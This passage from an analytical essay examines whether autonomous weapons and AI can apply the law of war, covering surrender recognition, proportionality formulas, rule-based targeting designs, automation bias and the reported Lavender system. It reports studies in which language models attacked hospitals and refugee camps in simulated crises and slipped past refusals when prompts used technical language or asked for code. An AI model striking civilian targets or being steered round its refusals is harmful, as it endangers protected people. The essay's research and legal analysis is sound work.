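This reply is persuasive for such a gun, as long as the radar measures correctly and the rule is right. The rule would stop the gun from attacking a missile that climbs slowly before it dives, for as long as it was climbing, so the navy would have to decide whether to accept that risk. The captain would know from the proof exactly what the network will not do, which no number of test firings could show.

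However, if engineers can write the rule in one sentence, they can also enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code that block any network output that breaks it, so they may not need to verify the network. A proof about the network is most useful when the rule is too complicated for a simple block, or when blocking an action at the last moment would be dangerous.

The same approach could help with the munition. Engineers can specify a search area, a time limit and a map of hospitals, even though they can't specify "civilian". Ordinary code can forbid any dive outside the area, after the limit or near a marked building, whatever the model's score, and established methods can prove that the code does so. These limits are among those that matter most to the ICRC, and the Pentagon's directive already requires them in part. The proof would depend on the munition's position reading being correct,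 so an enemy could still defeat the safeguard by sending false GPS signals, and the crew would have to plan for that.

Narrowing the target list solves only part of the problem. If the munition may attack only tanks, engineers no longer have to specify which trucks are military, and a picture contains most of what the model needs. They would still have to specify a wreck, a captured tank that now belongs to their own side, and a crew climbing out with its hands up. Training the model on examples of each may greatly reduce its errors, but the evidence that it handles those cases would be test results, which depend on the test conditions, rather than a proof.

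## Whether machines can make the law's judgments of context, and how people compare

Armies send soldiers into battle even though nobody can prove that they will recognize a surrender. The lack of such a proof for a machine-learning weapon therefore doesn't show that it would do worse than a soldier. Many critics make the stronger claim that the judgments the law requires depend so heavily on context that no engineering will enable a machine to make them. This claim is about competence, which is a separate question from whether the law reserves these judgments for people.

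Whether a machine can make the law's judgments of context depends on the target. A warship is fairly easy to judge, a civilian truck that briefly carries soldiers is harder, and a wounded soldier who may be surrendering is harder still.

### A warship and a borrowed truck

A warship is a military objective by nature, so a weapon mainly has to recognize it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this is feasible at sea. He notes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that every ship has a unique acoustic profile, which could help a weapon recognize both military and civilian ships. The ICRC accepts that a warship's contribution to the enemy's war effort varies less with context than that of most other objects.

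Some context still matters for warships, because a ship can surrender by lowering its flag, and a weapon that detects only engine noise will miss this. Engineers could add a camera, or a commander could keep watch, so the need for context makes automation harder but not impossible.

A truck's legal status depends on how people are using it. Suppose twenty soldiers climb into a flour truck at 9:00 and ride toward the front. At 9:40 they get out, and the driver turns for home. The truck is a military objective for about 40 minutes. The main obstacle to judging its status here is missing information. If a munition arrives at 9:45 and takes one picture, neither its software nor a person could tell from that picture alone that the soldiers have left. A machine that had followed the truck all morning, without ever confusing it with another, could have as much information as a human observer.

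Enemy plans are harder to observe. A truck outside a barracks may be there to collect soldiers or to deliver bread. The ICRC says the clues to such intentions are too varied and too dependent on context to fit a standardized target profile.

Newer software could use more than one profile. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes agents, built on large language models, that can plan a task, query databases and direct sensors. In one hypothetical example, a commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent searches all the sensor data and finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing. Such an agent could look for context that a munition's image classifier never receives. But a patch of blue is weak evidence, and the example doesn't show how often the agent would be right.

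### A wounded soldier who may be surrendering

Suppose a shell fragment hits a soldier in the thigh. He drops his rifle and crawls toward the attacker's lines with one arm raised. He may be surrendering, seeking a medic, waving in pain or crawling toward another weapon.

Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender and those whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone whose condition the attacker recognizes or, in the circumstances, should recognize.

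Sparrow assumes that some weapons will be able to tell military from civilian objects very accurately, and argues that they may still fail to recognize surrender. A robot might identify an enemy soldier by finding a body-sized heat source within half a meter of a radar reflection typical of a gun. It is much harder to tell that the soldier has dropped the gun, left cover and raised his hands. These movements can also mean different things in different situations, so the robot would have to interpret the soldier's intentions.

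Sparrow accepts that a sophisticated enough machine could in theory recognize surrender, since people can. In 2015 Sparrow expected the difficulty to last perhaps several decades, partly because computer vision was still poor in natural light and on moving machines. Computer vision has since improved, which weakens that part of the argument but not the part about context.

Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. It adds that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like a soldier preparing to shoulder it. A soldier's status as a lawful target can also change within seconds.

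*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics expect too much. The law requires a surrendering soldier to make his intention clear, so his enemies don't have to infer it. The article says machines can reliably recognize accepted gestures of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some autonomous platforms already do. It also argues that what an attacker should recognize depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman in a trench may hear a wounded man scream, and although a pilot or gunner usually can't, the law still allows aircraft and artillery.

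The reply is persuasive about clear surrenders, but less so about the man with the wounded thigh. He doesn't have to signal anything if he can no longer defend himself. A munition with a camera diving at him may get a better view than a pilot would. If its makers didn't program it to use that view, the army can't easily argue that the information was unavailable. The article itself accepts that attackers who can't recognize incapacity must limit their attacks to people who are clearly not incapacitated.

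The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow compares weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to act independently after release, with those on a "long leash". A missile's inability to recognize surrender matters less if it lands five seconds after launch, because its target has hardly any time to surrender. A whole platoon could surrender while a munition searches for half an hour.

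Engineers could program the munition to spare anyone whose status is unclear, since it never has to shoot in self-defense. An enemy could exploit this by faking surrender, which the law forbids but armies can't always prevent. The munition would then fail to attack many lawful targets, which would tempt its owners to make it less cautious.

None of this proves that machines must fail. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) attempts such a proof, using variations on the trolley problem (a thought experiment about whom to save) in which a machine provably can't meet the standards set for it. Some of these cases give the machine contradictory goals, which a person couldn't achieve either, so they don't show that people are better at judging.

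### What can be estimated and what must be valued

Noel Sharkey describes the hard problem of proportionality as deciding whether to strike at all. An attacker must first estimate the civilian harm and military advantage, and those estimates can turn out to be wrong.

Suppose the loitering munition is about to strike a tank parked beside a house. There is a 40 percent chance that five people are at home, and the blast would kill about half of the people inside. The expected number of deaths is

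0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1

If investigators visit the sites of 100 such strikes and find 300 dead civilians, the estimate of one death per strike was much too low, and engineers can correct it. But counting the dead cannot establish whether one expected civilian death is too many for destroying one tank.

Even the estimate is difficult. The ICRC says it must include any reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however distant. If a strike cuts a power line, for example, a hospital far away may lose electricity. The attacker also has to estimate what destroying the tank will achieve, which depends on the wider battle.

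Machines can do much of this work. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, note that software has already forecast civilian harm very accurately in carefully planned operations. Placing a value on that harm is harder. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is less clear whether a health worker's death weighs more than a farmer's, or whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would decide in the circumstances, and reasonable attackers can reach different decisions.

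### Writing the judgment down

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, an early attempt to put such judgments into software, sits between a robot's planning software and its weapon. It permits a proposed strike only if the strike breaks no prohibition drawn from the law of war and at least one obligation drawn from the mission's orders requires it. It then searches the available weapons and ways of aiming them for a combination that would carry out the strike with less harm to civilians.

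In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stops it from firing because the site is protected. This works because someone has already entered the cemetery's location and the ban on attacking it into the software. The governor can apply a rule consistently, but it depends on other systems to establish the facts and on people to choose the acceptable level of harm.

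Zurek and colleagues propose a hybrid. Machine learning could help with recognizing situations and predicting results, while explicit rules carry out the legal tests, so that investigators can see why the system allowed a strike. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The system lists possible combinations of target, weapon and method of delivery.
2. It removes those aimed at protected people or objects.
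3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining option and their probabilities.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm, then averages the scores according to those probabilities.
5. It applies tests for proportionality, minimizing harm, treaty restrictions and the commander's goals, and ranks the options that pass by military advantage.

If no option passes, the system doesn't attack. In simplified form, the proportionality test is

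expected civilian harm ≤ p × expected military advantage

Here p is the ratio of harm to advantage at which harm becomes excessive. Suppose a strike scores 12 for advantage and 6 for harm. If p is 0.4, the limit on harm is 4.8 and the system forbids the strike. If p is 0.6, the limit is 7.2 and the system allows it. The legal judgment lies in choosing p and the scores.

The scores could come from a formula or from a model trained on examples that people have rated. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that scoring harm and advantage is the hardest and most controversial part of their design. They also assume a working filter for protected people and objects, so the system doesn't solve the problem of the wounded soldier. Their earlier paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), includes an experimental check of the model, which can show that the rules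 work as designed but not that the values are right.

Even the rule for minimizing harm requires a choice. Under Article 57, attackers must minimize civilian harm, but the system selects the option with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. Shelling an empty supply hut might score 1 for advantage and 0.1 for harm, a ratio of 10, while destroying a missile launcher might score 10 and 2, a ratio of 5. The system would select the hut, but the commander's goals may rule it out as too trivial. If the tests run side by side, as the paper allows, neither strike would then pass both.

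One strength of the design is that a commander can use part of it without the rest. For example, the software could forecast harm and suggest a smaller bomb, while the commander decides whether the remaining harm is excessive.

### Judgment without a formula

The ICRC objects to the whole approach. It says that whether a person is a combatant or an object is a military objective depends on context and values, and that such judgments are hard to reduce entirely to a formula.

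But people make these judgments without a formula too. Zurek and colleagues point out that a commander probably couldn't explain exactly how much weight they gave each additional death or injury. A trained model might learn from examples to match the decisions of competent commanders, much as it learns to recognize tanks, even though nobody can write the rule down.

DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, explores this idea in medicine. It studies triage after mass casualties, when medics must decide whom to treat first and trusted experts may disagree. Researchers try to measure the traits that shape a person's decisions, build algorithms that decide similarly, and test whether people would delegate to an algorithm whose choices resemble their own. This approach doesn't need a single right answer. But medics are trying to save everyone they can, so success at triage wouldn't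 show that a machine can weigh civilian deaths against the military value of destroying a tank.

Another DARPA program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The program doesn't build weapons. Its benchmarks could reveal that a system can handle an empty sea but not a street, if their designers include difficult scenarios.

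A fair test of the learned approach would give the same cases to a machine and a panel of experienced officers and lawyers. If the machine disagreed with the panelists no more often than they disagreed with each other, critics could hardly call it incompetent at those cases. It could still fail in a war unlike the examples it learned from. It could also learn the panel's prejudices, such as treating every young man near a fighter as a fighter. If an army installed the same model in every munition, the whole army would apply the same contestable judgment as policy.

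### How language models handle the law

Large language models can read an intelligence report and write about proportionality, so they are better suited to questions of context than image classifiers. Recent studies suggest that language models are better at stating the rules than at applying them.

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for help in breaking the ICRC's 161 customary rules of IHL. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and that the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 percent. Mavi and colleagues found that the models were more vulnerable when prompts used technical language or asked for computer code. Even the difficult prompts described something unlawful, but a weapon would have to work out for itself that, for example,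 the truck in front of it had returned to civilian use.

Models behaved worse when they had to choose their own actions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, a single model played six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes and included attacks on a hospital and a refugee camp.

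Llama attacked at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, averaging 3.47 such strikes per run. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs, averaging 1.50, and Gemini in about a sixth, averaging 0.90. These strikes were a small share of the 252 actions available in a run, but even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp is unlawful. GPT-4o's near-perfect refusals in the earlier test were therefore a poor predictor of how it would act in a simulated war.

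Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value, based on the average of three historical attacks. The average value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 later. Drinkall cautions that these values are useful only for comparison, since they ignore factors such as the time of day and any warnings. The models were playing a game with a fixed set of options, so the results don't predict how a system built for an army would behave.

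*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with country names removed. The scenarios included dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected sites. The table shows how often five of the models complied with the scenarios' legal constraints and how often they identified them.

| Model | Complied | Identified the constraint |
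|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The last two are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are closer to what might fit on a weapon. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. The uncompressed small models also took about half a minute to reach a decision. A munition flying at 30 meters a second would travel roughly 900 meters in that time.

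Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations. The stronger models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Most violations seemed to occur because a model overlooked a legal constraint, so better training or a separate check might prevent some of them. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

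The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. Three experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three of the nine language models being tested used them to mark the answers. The checklists make marking more consistent, but they can't settle what counts as excessive when reasonable lawyers disagree. Without scores for officers and military lawyers on the same scenarios, nobody can say whether 92 percent is better or worse than human performance.

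Models perform worse on human rights law, a related body of law. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested models on realistic scenarios written with human rights lawyers and other professionals. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and their scores on particular tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. Human rights law differs from IHL, and the pilot was small, but the range shows that a model can handle one part of a legal problem and fail badly at another.

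Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on all these tests, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of machines. They are better evidence that an army can't assume a model will make good targeting decisions just because it can explain the law.

### How well people judge

Experts also disagree about proportionality. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh military advantage against civilian harm in the same way. It added that commanders with different training, combat experience or national histories might also disagree in close cases.

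In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues ran an experiment on how experts apply proportionality in war and found little agreement about how much civilian harm was acceptable. This weakens any case for human control that depends on people reliably reaching the right answer. It also makes a machine harder to test, because engineers can't measure its accuracy without an agreed answer. Experts can still disagree and judge well, since the law allows a range of reasonable decisions, but an officer who orders a clearly excessive attack is wrong even if nobody can say exactly where the limit lies.

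People sometimes judge worse with a machine's help than without it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed problems that the aid did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

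In a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers might behave differently. But the result suggests that a short course on AI could make some operators worse at overseeing it.

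### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israel's reported use of Lavender in Gaza is the best-known example of hurried human review. Lavender recommended people as targets and humans approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target and that Lavender had a 10 percent error rate. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

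According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer gave the 20-second figure, and the main check was whether the target was a man. The error rate came from a sample of several hundred names that the army reportedly examined. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the people marked by mistake included police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name.

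Israel's military denies this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The records are not public, so outsiders can't check either account.

Two of the officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted. The military says it assesses each strike individually. If the officers are right, people had already reduced proportionality to something like Zurek and colleagues' p, with no machine making the decision. A commander who applies a fixed number to every house is not exercising the contextual judgment the ICRC wants, even though a human approves the strike.

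### Removing the reviewer or improving the review

When human approval adds little, removing it makes sense if a person can't contribute, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. But in the reported Lavender cases, the people targeted were often at home, so there was usually time for a better check.

Suppose a system wrongly marks 100 people in a list of 1,000. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name would need less than six hours for the whole list, and might catch five of the mistakes. Removing the reviewer would save those hours and put five more people in danger. A reviewer who spent an hour on each name would need 1,000 hours, but might catch 60. These catch rates are invented. An army already has reason to test the machine's error rate, and it could also measure its reviewers' real catch rates by secretly adding known mistakes to the list.

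An army could also show reviewers the evidence before the machine's recommendation, require a second source, and limit how many targets each person approves in a day. These steps would slow the attack, which is a real military disadvantage. If an army decides it can't accept the delay, it should expect more mistaken strikes and must include those in its assessment of civilian harm.

A better final check may not be enough if software has already shaped everything the reviewer sees. Davidovic argues that language-model agents take over much of the interpretation when they choose which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and which goals to prioritize. A commander may then think carefully before approving a target but have no practical way to question the interpretation behind it. Davidovic concludes that, under current and foreseeable conditions, armies can't justify using some of these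 agents to combine battlefield data or manage lethal operations, though a complete ban on such uses seems unrealistic.

Human staff officers also filter information for their commanders. But a commander can ask an officer why a report is missing, compare the answer with someone else's, and discipline the officer for hiding it. A commander could ask some of the same questions about an agent's filtering if the agent kept a usable record of what it discarded. For the flour truck, that record might include a driver's call at 9:41 to say that the soldiers had left and he was on his way home.
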